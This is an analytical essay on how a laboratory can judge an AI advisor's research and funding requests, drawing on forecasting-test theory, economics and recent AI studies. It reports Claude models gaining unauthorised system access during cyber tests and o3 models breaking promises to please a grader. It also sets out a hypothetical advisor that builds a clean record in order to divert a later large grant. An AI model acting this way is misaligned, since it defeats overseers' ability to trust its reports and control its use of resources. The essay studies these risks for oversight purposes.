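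The liver fibrosis case, in which two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of Gary Peltz's two did, fits the more optimistic results, but it is only an anecdote. If Peltz and the agent were equally good at picking drugs, both successes would still be among the agent's three picks 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4). Picking drugs for a test someone else has designed is also a narrower skill than deciding which experiment to run. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind that agents need to know when they don't know, and the company says that giving them reliable confidence estimates in open-ended research is an unsolved problem.

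### Ideas that look better before anyone tests them

A panel must judge a resource request before the experiment is run, with only a proposal to go on. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts' ratings of proposals match ratings of the finished work. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other reviewers had given the proposals.

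| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure the two reviews shared. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but not significantly so when each idea counted once. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work, and they rarely noticed missing comparisons or high computing costs until someone had run the experiments.

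The study bears on both value and success. Its reviewers could follow every proposal, yet their ratings before the work was done correlated only weakly with the ratings after it. A panel that cannot follow the reasoning is unlikely to do better, so its enthusiasm for a proposal should count for little.

The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, and were all about ways of prompting a language model. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with current models. The closest newer test, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), asked six recent models to read new papers, propose small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold, and rank them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the low-ranked ones, and three models judged the results. They rated 194 experiments sound, valuable and new.

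The models were much worse at choosing among their proposals. Their first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that it was better than taking the first experiment the model listed. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the list of experiments, forecast about as well. The extra research behind a proposal had therefore not measurably improved the forecasts. The experiments were small, using at most 45 minutes on one chip, and AI models did all the judging.

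Kanke also found that success depended on the threshold a model set for itself. Four sets of proposals on one paper included the same basic experiment, and the judges thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three sets required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. A laboratory that counts an advisor's successes should therefore check how demanding the thresholds were.

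Evidence on value alone is less favourable to AI, but it is limited. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the firm preferences of experienced researchers. The best model agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be close to chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with what research communities went on to publish. The agents reached only 18% of the human level in matching ideas.

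Both tests reward agreement with people, so a system with better judgment than people would score badly. This explanation for low scores is hard to rule out, but it looks weak for current agents. Reviewers for *IdeaTaste* rated the agents' proposals below human papers overall, and the gap in execution ratings was widest for proposals unlike any human work.

Using another model as the reviewer does not solve the problem. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models can spot unsound research before anyone spends money on it. Kanke reports that models asked to do this are strongly biased toward approval. In Goldman's terms, a reviewer that approves nearly everything adds little evidence, even if it understands the argument.

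### Estimating what the work will cost

AI systems tend to underestimate the resources they will need. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 software problems. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token. Although the models could inspect the code before answering, all eight tended to predict too few tokens. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, which means that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for only about 15% of the variation in actual use.

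Some of that error is unavoidable. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, the attempt that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a programmer were also only weakly correlated with the agents' token use, though this test is slightly unfair because the experts were estimating human effort.

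A single forecast at the start may also be unfair to the models, since a project manager would revise it as the work went on. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for an estimate at every step. They let an agent finish a task and recorded what it used. Then they replayed the record to the same agent, stopping after each step to ask how much more it would need. The agent had to give a lower and an upper limit or declare the task impossible. An answer of "between 400 and 700 tokens" counted as an optimistic miss if the rest of the task had taken 900.

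Researchers tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, software repair, and a simulated warehouse where the agent had to manage money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the agents underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. This bias held at every stage of the work. Even in the best combination, the true figure fell within the agent's estimated range only about half the time. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging their budgets, so a laboratory cannot assume that an advisor's budgets are sound because its science is successful.

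The agents also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Their warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run the first time the agent called the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. This rule lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because it sometimes ended a run that would have succeeded. It also missed many failures. With Claude Opus 4.7, it stopped only 62 of 169 failed runs.

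Both teams used small tasks and models that several newer ones now outperform. Lin and colleagues found that weaker models were more optimistic, so newer ones may do better. The agents also had nothing to gain from a low or high answer, unlike an advisor that might misstate its needs to win a grant.

The bias is consistent enough that a funder should expect the real cost to exceed an agent's estimate, as it often does with human estimates for very large projects. It is harder to know how much to add, because the size of the error varies so much between tasks. Measuring may work better than asking the agent for an estimate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used a cheap trial run to predict the token cost of a new coding task.

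### Spending a fixed budget

Results are better for using a budget well, which is a different skill from predicting how large it must be. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps a tree of competing plans and decides after each attempt whether to test another plan or develop a new one. The system spreads its effort across many plans early on and, as the budget runs down, concentrates on those that have scored well.

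The system chooses among tested branches with probability proportional to Q^α, where Q is a branch's average score and α is 1 divided by the remaining share of the budget, but at most 10. Suppose two branches have scored 0.8 and 0.6. With the whole budget left, α is 1 and the system picks the better branch 57% of the time. With a quarter left, α is 4 and this rises to 76%. With a tenth left, it is about 95%.

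On 12 AI research tasks, the system scored 10.3% higher on average than a simpler system, AutoResearch. It had the same token budget and made 50.6% fewer attempts. The budget covered only tokens, so the result does not show that the system would save computing hours or laboratory time. The designers also set the spending rule, and the models did not have to judge how much budget they needed. A laboratory could do the same by setting the total budget and letting the advisor divide it among experiments.

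### When should an AI's request outweigh an expert's?

In AI research, an AI's choice of computer experiment now deserves more weight than an expert's when the experiments are cheap to run and quick to score. In this fairly narrow setting, an expert who objects to the AI's next experiment is probably wrong, and the laboratory will soon learn who was right. The same may be true in other fields where experiments run on a computer, but that is an argument by analogy, so the laboratory should test the advisor in the field concerned.

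For laboratory experiments, an expert's view on which to do first should still carry more weight than an AI advisor's, especially when each attempt takes weeks or uses up a sample. The expert's view should also carry more weight on how valuable a result would be. A laboratory loses little by discounting the advisor's view here, since people can usually judge for themselves whether they want a result. No study has compared an AI's budget for a research project with an expert's, so the director has no good reason to prefer either budget to the recorded costs of similar work.

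The $50 million request combines these cases. The order in which the advisor wants to run the simulations deserves considerable weight, provided the advisor has done well on similar ones. Its choice of the two materials to measure deserves less, because the laboratory can make few attempts and the results come slowly. The director should assume that finishing the plan will cost more than $50 million.

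## Can tests of past performance expose a false expert?

People can collect an AI advisor's track record without following its reasoning, and Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence about human experts. But an expert who knows how a client will score the record can aim for a good score without knowing anything about the subject. Economists and statisticians have worked out the limits of this strategy. They had human forecasters in mind, but their proofs assume only that the forecaster can calculate and choose at random, so the main theorems apply unchanged to AI systems.

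### Passing a test without knowing anything

Suppose an advisor gives a plan a 70% chance of working and the plan fails. The forecast may still have been right. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, raise the same puzzle about a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain on a day when it rains. A single outcome cannot settle the matter, so testers look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p that it uses, about a share p of the events it rated at p actually happen. Of the plans that an advisor rates at 70%, about 70% should work. The calibration score measures the average squared gap:

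K = (1/t) × Σ (c_s − ā(c_s))²

Here t is the number of forecasts, c_s is the s-th forecast, and ā(c_s) is the share that happened among all events given that forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has K = 0.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes an easier test that an ignorant forecaster can cheat. The tester compares only the average forecast of rain with the share of days on which it rained. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. He forecasts 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative, and 0% when it is positive. The total then never moves more than 0.5 from zero, whatever the weather, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share. He would pass the test even though his forecasts are useless to a farmer.

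The full calibration test is harder to pass, because the forecaster has to be right separately for every probability he uses. No fixed rule can guarantee passing it. If it rained whenever the rule gave a forecast below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, every forecast would miss by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can avoid this by randomising. In an example from *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022), he announces 30% or 60% with equal probability, so even an opponent who controlled the weather could not know in advance which forecast to contradict. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises in the right way can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, for any sequence of events.

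### Why stricter tests fail too

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that no test in a very broad class can reliably expose a false expert, however well it is designed. Fortnow and Vohra explain in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes a test, one with no knowledge of the future can probably pass it too.

Olszewski and Sandroni give a precise version for tests that use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts the expert actually made. Suppose an expert who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then for any δ above zero, an ignorant expert can pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever the outcomes. If a laboratory requires that a true expert pass at least 95% of the time, an ignorant one can pass at least 94.9% of the time. The test's false-pass rate,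 the probability of passing when the claim under test is false, is then so high that a pass is hardly evidence. Collecting more data does not help, and Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended the result to infinitely long records, except for tests too exotic for anyone to carry out.

The proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew how Nature would choose the events, including any randomising, he could report the resulting probabilities and pass, because the test passes everyone who reports the truth. This guarantee, meant to protect true experts, also gives a false expert a good reply to every strategy Nature might use. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then implies that one randomised strategy does almost as well against all of them, so he can cheat the test without knowing which one he faces.

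The forecaster needs to know the test to manipulate it. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni give a two-day example in which the test may reject a true expert with probability up to 5/8. An ignorant expert who knows the test can pass with probability close to 3/8. But for any strategy he picks without knowing the test, there is some test that he passes with probability at most 1/4. Keeping the test secret therefore helps, provided the expert cannot guess how the tester will choose it. An AI advisor that has learned from the published literature probably knows the standard tests.

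### Ruling out a colour at random

An example from Olszewski and Sandroni's *Falsifiability* (2008) shows what randomising achieves. Alice will draw a ball from an urn and wants to know what is inside. Bob may have looked, or he may be bluffing. If he told her that any colour was possible, no draw could prove him wrong, so she asks him to name a colour that will not come up. She pays him u for an answer and charges him d if she draws that colour.

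Suppose there are ten colours, the payment is $100 and the penalty is $900. If Bob has not looked, he can name a colour at random. Whatever the urn contains, he will be wrong one time in ten, so he expects to make 100 − 900/10 = $10 and accepts the deal. Alice could deter him with a penalty above $1,000. But any penalty large enough to do that would also deter him if he had looked and found equal numbers of every colour, because he would still be wrong one time in ten.

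The same trick defeats a test that looks much more demanding. In *Testable Forecasts*, Pomatto (2019) describes a tester who passes any forecaster whose theory gave the actual events a higher probability than her own benchmark theory did. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. A false expert can copy the benchmark, pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible and spread its probability over the others. Every other sequence is then slightly more probable under his theory than under hers, so he fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The tester could require him to beat her benchmark by a wide margin, but then she would reject a true expert whenever the truth was close to her benchmark.

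### Ways out and what they assume

One solution is to ask the expert for a complete theory at the start, instead of only forecasts of the next event. The theory must include predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). True experts are likely to pass it, and no ignorant strategy is sure to. An advisor whose reasoning nobody can follow could still supply such predictions, for example that if one alloy cracks, a second will too. However, the test may take very long to work. Olszewski and Sandroni also proved that for any period fixed in advance, an ignorant expert can randomise so as to survive that long, so a laboratory that must decide this year cannot rely on the test to expose one in time.

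A tester can also refuse to consider some theories. In one of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples, she excludes any theory that puts too many of its forecasts near 50%, and passes an expert only if his theory made the actual events many times more probable than coin tosses would. Given enough data, an expert with a sharp and correct theory is likely to pass, while an ignorant one has no strategy that works in every permitted case. However, she also rejects an expert who truthfully reports even odds. A funder can accept this drawback, since an advisor who gives every plan a 50% chance doesn't help the funder choose among them.

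Other restrictions have greater drawbacks. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Their test works for the kinds of theory that statisticians normally use, but not if the expert may propose any theory at all. Pomatto found that, in general, a good test exists exactly when some weighted average of the permitted theories is very different from every one of them. In each case the tester must decide beforehand what an acceptable theory looks like. This is a serious problem with a superhuman advisor, whose theory may be true but of a kind its testers did not think to permit.

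The theorems also require a test to protect true experts in every conceivable world, which is a demanding standard. Silva's *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (2020) shows how much the result changes when the tester has expectations about which worlds are likely. Suppose an expert forecasts the chance of rain and passes if the outcome he forecast as more likely happens. In the worst case, the true chance of rain is 50%, and a true expert passes half the time, no more often than a guesser. But if the true chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, a true expert passes three times in four on average. A tester who initially gave the expert a 50% chance of being genuine should then raise it to 60% after one pass, and to 98% after ten independent passes in a row.

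*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) proposes a formal test that compares an expert's forecasts with the tester's own. To pass, the expert must eventually outperform the tester, and his forecasts must not converge on hers too quickly. The tester assigns zero probability to an ignorant expert passing. An expert who knows the true probabilities fails only if the tester would soon have learned them herself and so had little need for him.

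Testing experts against each other can expose a false one. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired accuracy, within a fixed time. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks each expert's calibration on the occasions when the experts give a particular pair of forecasts. If one expert repeatedly puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% while another puts it at 30%, the frequency of rises on those occasions cannot match both forecasts. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do, and a false expert tested alongside a true one fails except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

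If neither expert is genuine, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test will still pick one as the winner. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version that two false experts can almost never both pass, but it also fails some genuine experts. The stricter version works only if the experts do not coordinate their random choices. Two copies of one AI model could easily make the same choices, so a laboratory that tests its advisor against a rival should pick a rival with a different origin. The laboratory's own specialists could serve as the rival, since the comparison requires only forecasts and outcomes.

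A few researchers have asked whether cheating might take too much computation. Fortnow and Vohra describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving computationally hard problems. But *Can theories be tested?* proves that if an efficient algorithm generates the events, an ignorant forecaster using an efficient algorithm can probably pass every efficient test that true experts pass. Relying on this difficulty would be unwise against an advisor with a great deal of computing power.

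### Making ignorance expensive

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) revisit Alice's contract but let the informed expert buy more information before answering. They argue that asking for a theory that events could refute then does expose worthless theories. Suppose the tester pays 250 for a theory that rules something out and charges 600 if events refute it. An ignorant expert who picks one of two possibilities at random is wrong half the time, so he expects to earn 250 − 600/2 = −50 and declines. An informed expert can pay 50 for an experiment that points to the right answer with probability 3/4. He expects to earn 250 − 600/4 − 50 = 50, so he accepts, and the tester can tell which kind of expert she has by whether he signs.

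For this to work, the experiment must be useful only to someone who is already informed. If the ignorant expert could buy the same answer for 50, he would expect the same profit and sign too. This condition may be realistic in research, where someone who does not understand the material may be unable to interpret the output of a quick simulation.

The contract also depends on the ignorant expert knowing that he is ignorant. An expert who is wrongly certain that red is impossible expects to keep the whole 250, so he signs. Current AI systems may not meet this condition, since Lin and colleagues found that agents called doomed tasks feasible until they had used much of their budget.

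A penalty may also mean nothing to an AI. These models assume that the expert wants to avoid the penalty, but an AI advisor owns no money, so a fine takes nothing from it. The laboratory could fine the developer instead, which would give the company a reason to hold back an advisor it distrusts. But the contract would then test what the developer knows, and the developer may understand the $50 million plan no better than the director's panels do.

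A threat to refuse future requests might influence a system that needs later grants to pursue its aims. The director cannot assume that her advisor has such aims, and if it does, she has a new reason to worry about the current request. Developers can also train a system on the results of its past requests. This could reduce its false claims, but it does not make the system weigh a possible loss before it asks, as Bob does. The evidence for these contracts concerns people who dislike losing money, or mathematical models of such people, so a laboratory should not take an AI's willingness to accept a penalty as a sign that its plan is sound.

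### An honest record with a bad purpose

The false experts in these theorems lack knowledge. A knowledgeable advisor acting in bad faith is harder to detect, because its good record can reflect real knowledge. Game theorists have long studied players who behave well for strategic reasons. Kreps and Wilson (1982) observe in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that people in a long game may try early on to acquire a reputation for being tough or benevolent. Their model shows that a little uncertainty about a player's motives can be enough to make this rational.

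Suppose an advisor wants to divert resources for its own ends and expects the laboratory to stop all grants once it is caught. It can misuse a $100,000 request now, or behave well and hope for a $50 million one later. If it values resources in proportion to their price, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of getting the large grant is above 1 in 500. An advisor that plans ahead would therefore carry out every small request faultlessly. An honest advisor would do the same, so good results cannot distinguish the two. If the laboratory's director began with a 5% suspicion that her advisor was patient and dishonest, twenty perfect results should leave that suspicion at 5%. The results would still be evidence that the advisor was not incompetent or impatient.

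Better forecasting tests cannot close this gap, because the advisor's forecasts are true. The advisor's record is also weakest as evidence when the director most needs it, which is when a very large request follows small ones. This argument rests on the incentives alone. It does not assume that current systems scheme in this way, and it does not establish how likely such aims are.

A record can also mislead when nobody diverts anything. Silva mainly studies a fake expert who gives good advice because her clients bring information that she can pass on to the next client. His example is the oracle of Delphi, whose priests heard news from influential visitors across the Greek world. Under certain conditions, even observers who see every success and failure never learn that the expert has no special ability. An AI advisor's success may similarly depend in part on what a laboratory's staff told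 it about earlier samples and failures. That information may no longer help when the advisor works on an extreme environment the staff know little about. The laboratory can check for this by scoring the advisor on some problems without giving it the staff's notes.

### What a record can still show

A forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups with different results. Lower is better for all three scores. Foster and Hart (2026) use this classic result in *Proper Calibeating* and argue that expertise shows in the refinement score.

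Imagine 100 plans of which 50 will work, and three advisors who rate them:

| Advisor's forecasts | What happens | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every plan | 50 of 100 work | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% for half, 10% for the rest | 45 of 50 work, then 5 of 50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 99% for half, 1% for the rest | 45 of 50 work, then 5 of 50 | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

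The first advisor is perfectly calibrated but useless. The third is overconfident, but the director would much rather have its advice, and she can correct the overconfidence by reading its 99% as 90%. Foster and Hart prove that this kind of correction works in general, for a broad family of scoring methods. A second forecaster can replace each rating the original forecaster gives with the running average of past outcomes for that rating. The new forecasts keep the original forecaster's expertise and remove the calibration error, apart from a gap that shrinks as the record grows.

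A forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under every bounded scoring method that rewards honest probabilities. Refinement does not carry over in this way, so one advisor may be better than another under the Brier score but worse under a different method. A laboratory that compares advisors should therefore score them by what it would have gained or lost by acting on their forecasts.

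No trick can guarantee a good refinement score, since even a true expert would score badly on events that nobody can predict. A test that requires a good refinement score therefore fails some true experts, so the theorems don't apply to it. For example, the laboratory could choose 20 plans, about half of which it expects to work, ask the advisor for a yes or no on each before running them, and require at least 15 correct answers. An advisor that tossed coins would pass about 2% of the time, while one that judged 90% of such plans correctly would pass about 99% of the time. The laboratory must choose the plans itself, because the advisor could choose easy ones. It should also keep the list balanced, since a guesser who knew that most plans fail could score well by always answering no.

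If the advisor passed, the director would have good evidence that it can tell which plans of that kind will work, even if no panel can explain how. That evidence weakens the more a new plan differs from those 20 in subject or size, and the $50 million campaign may differ in both.

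## What if the AI wants the resources for another purpose?

An advisor that judged 18 of 20 test plans correctly would have shown that it knows something about materials. It could still use $50 million of compute and instrument time for something the director never approved, so she also needs evidence about its aims.

### Resources help with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reason for concern in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would help it find better moves, so it has a reason to acquire more unless its designers take precautions. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so a system with more of these can achieve almost any goal more fully.

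The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, including acquiring resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a laboratory cannot infer that an advisor's aims are good from its intelligence.

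Critics have disputed several parts of the argument. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out how a rational agent with random desires would tend to choose. He found a tendency to preserve those desires and to prefer choices that leave more options later, but no general tendency to acquire resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), that in many simple environments the best policy for most goals keeps options open. A large computing budget does keep options open, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. But Turner's theorem applies to agents that act optimally, which trained systems don't.

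Developers also deliberately reward models for honesty and restraint, among other things, and a model that has really learned to stay within its instructions has no use for an extra computing cluster. Some goals need few resources anyway, and each extra request gives people a reason to ask questions.

These objections seem strong against the prediction that AI systems will generally seize resources. They are much weaker against a narrower claim, which is still enough to worry a funder. If an advisor has another goal and pursues it over a long period, more resources would probably help, so it has a reason to ask for them.

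The argument applies more to compute, the most general resource, than to a week on an instrument that measures how alloys deform at high temperature. So a request for the instrument is better evidence that the advisor wants to study alloys than a request for compute would be.

An AI system can also misuse resources when its only goal is its assigned task, like the chess robot. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported a similar incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately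 run the models without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they do show that a laboratory should stay cautious even when an advisor is committed to the stated result.

### How much does a request show?

By Bayes' rule, a request is weaker evidence of need if the advisor might have another goal. Suppose the director believes that half of all plans like this one need $50 million. An honest advisor would ask for that sum in 90% of the cases where the plan needs it and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't, so its request would raise the probability of real need from 50% to 90%. An advisor that wanted the money for something else would ask whether or not the plan needed it, so its request would leave the probability at 50%.

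If the director thinks there is a 20% chance that her advisor is dishonest, the request raises the probability of real need to 77%. It also raises the chance that the advisor is dishonest to 33%, because the dishonest advisor asks twice as often as the honest one. If she initially thinks the chance of dishonesty is only 1%, the probability of need rises to 89%, almost as high as if she were sure the advisor was honest.

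So instrumental convergence by itself gives little reason to distrust a request. How much reason there is depends on how likely the advisor is to have another goal, which is a question about actual systems. Even a small probability can matter if misuse would be very harmful.

### What a biased advisor can convey

An advisor that wants only somewhat more than the plan needs can still be a poor source of budgets. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from such an advisor. In their model, an expert knows a fact that the decision-maker doesn't and sends a message about it. The expert gives up nothing by sending the message, and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel had people in mind, but their mathematics requires only that both sides act strategically.

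Their standard example fits the laboratory's problem. Suppose the plan could need any amount from nothing to $50 million, all equally likely, and only the advisor knows how much. Let m be the true need as a fraction of $50 million. The director wants to grant exactly m. The advisor wants m + b, where the bias b is 0.05, or $2.5 million. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants, and both sides know all of this.

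The advisor cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the director believed every figure, the advisor would add $2.5 million. If she subtracted $2.5 million from every figure, the advisor would add $5 million, and each larger subtraction would lead the advisor to add more. The advisor can credibly send only coarse messages, such as "small", "medium" and "large", each covering a range of needs.

An advisor whose plan lies on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise advisors near the border would gain by sending the message for the other range. The director grants the midpoint of the range that each message reports. The border advisor wants the border plus b, so that amount must lie halfway between the two midpoints. The upper range must therefore be 4b wider than the lower one.

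With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three ranges of widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 fill the scale if w = 0.133, which puts the cut points at 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges would need more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is longer than the whole scale. The advisor can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages:

| Message | What the plan needs | What the director grants | Typical error |
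|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $0 to $6.7 million | $3.3 million | $1.9 million |
| Medium | $6.7 to $23.3 million | $15 million | $4.8 million |
| Large | $23.3 to $50 million | $36.7 million | $7.7 million |

The typical error here is the standard deviation of the true need within each range. The "large" message covers 53% of the scale. If every advisor in that range asks for $50 million, the director learns only that the plan needs more than $23.3 million. Large requests convey the least because an advisor that wants extra money is always tempted to move up a category. The grant in the higher category removes that temptation only if it is far enough above the border, which requires a wide category.

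The advice is still worth having. Without it, the director would grant $25 million and typically be wrong by $14.4 million. With it, the typical error averages $6.3 million across the three messages. The advisor's bias does not bring it more money overall, since the grants average $25 million, which is also the plans' average need. Both sides would be better off if the advisor could prove that it was reporting the true figure.

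The larger the advisor's bias, the less information its messages convey. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, or $12.5 million, they convey none. They also convey none if the advisor always wants as much as it can get, whatever the plan needs.

People tend to be more truthful than this model predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang ran the game with human players and reported in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006) that the messages carried more information than the theory predicts. Language models may have learned a similar habit from human writing, but that is a guess that a laboratory would have to test. The game model also assumes that the director can verify nothing, which is too pessimistic when a request includes something the director can check, such as the hourly price of an instrument.

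### Granting less than the plan deserves

Companies have long had a version of this problem. Division managers usually know more than headquarters about what a project will cost, and they like large budgets. In *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (1985), Rick Antle and Gary Eppen found that headquarters does best by committing to a strict standard, which means refusing some projects it would fund if it could see their true costs.

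For example, suppose success is worth $60 million and the true cost is equally likely to be anything from $20 million to $60 million. If the director knew the cost, she could fund every plan at cost and gain $20 million on average. If she pays whatever the advisor asks for, up to $60 million, the advisor will ask for $60 million and she will gain nothing.

She can do better by announcing one fixed budget, B, in millions of dollars, which the advisor may take or leave. The advisor takes it if the plan costs no more than B, and keeps whatever is left over. The director's expected gain is

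(60 − B) × (B − 20)/40,

which is highest when B = 40, where it comes to $10 million. She then turns away half of the plans even though all of them were worth their cost, and the plans she funds receive $10 million more than they need on average. An honest request for $50 million would be among the refusals. She also has to hold firm, because if she makes exceptions for persuasive cases, every advisor will present one.

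*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, 1996) models a headquarters that can conduct costly audits of managers' spending requests. A manager gets a basic spending limit and may ask for more, but asking brings some chance of an audit. Even under the best such arrangement, the most productive projects receive less capital than headquarters would give them if it had full information.

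The director in Crawford and Sobel's example responds to each message as she sees fit, and she too would do better if she could commit in advance. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a decision-maker is often better off letting a slightly biased expert make the choice than asking for a report. The director could let the advisor take any sum up to $47.5 million, which would reduce the typical error from $6.3 million to $2.4 million. This works only if the bias really is small. If the advisor took the maximum every time, the best ceiling would be $25 million, the same sum she would have granted without advice.

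The case for applying these remedies to AI rests on an analogy that fails in an important way. A manager who knows that $40 million is too little for the project will decline the offer, so the fixed budget screens out expensive plans. An advisor that wants the compute for something else doesn't need to finish the plan, so it would accept almost any budget. A ceiling limits what such an advisor can divert, but the director can't infer the advisor's purpose from its acceptance. Antle and Eppen's managers also merely waste the surplus. If an advisor could do real harm with it, the ceiling should be lower than Antle and Eppen's reasoning suggests.

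### What are current systems trying to achieve?

In the economic models, the advisor's bias is known. With an AI system, someone has to measure it, and the best recent experiments are about approval and cheating rather than requests for resources.

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce what scores well. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these goals by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other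 learned the reverse. Both copies then had to either keep an explicit promise or break it to complete a coding task. A difference between their choices indicates that beliefs about the grader influence the model's behaviour.

They did not simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Each rate is based on about 300 attempts.

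The researchers found a weaker version of the same trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the conflicts were over style, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, but their behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The version that had learned to cheat shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

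A funding panel resembles a grader. If a developer rewards an advisor each time a panel approves its request, the advisor may learn to write what panels approve, including budgets of the size they expect. The experiments make this more plausible, but they involved promises and code rather than budgets, and o3 is now an old model. They also do not show that any model wanted resources. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both valuing approval for its own sake and seeking it to protect some other aim, and their measurements cannot distinguish the two.

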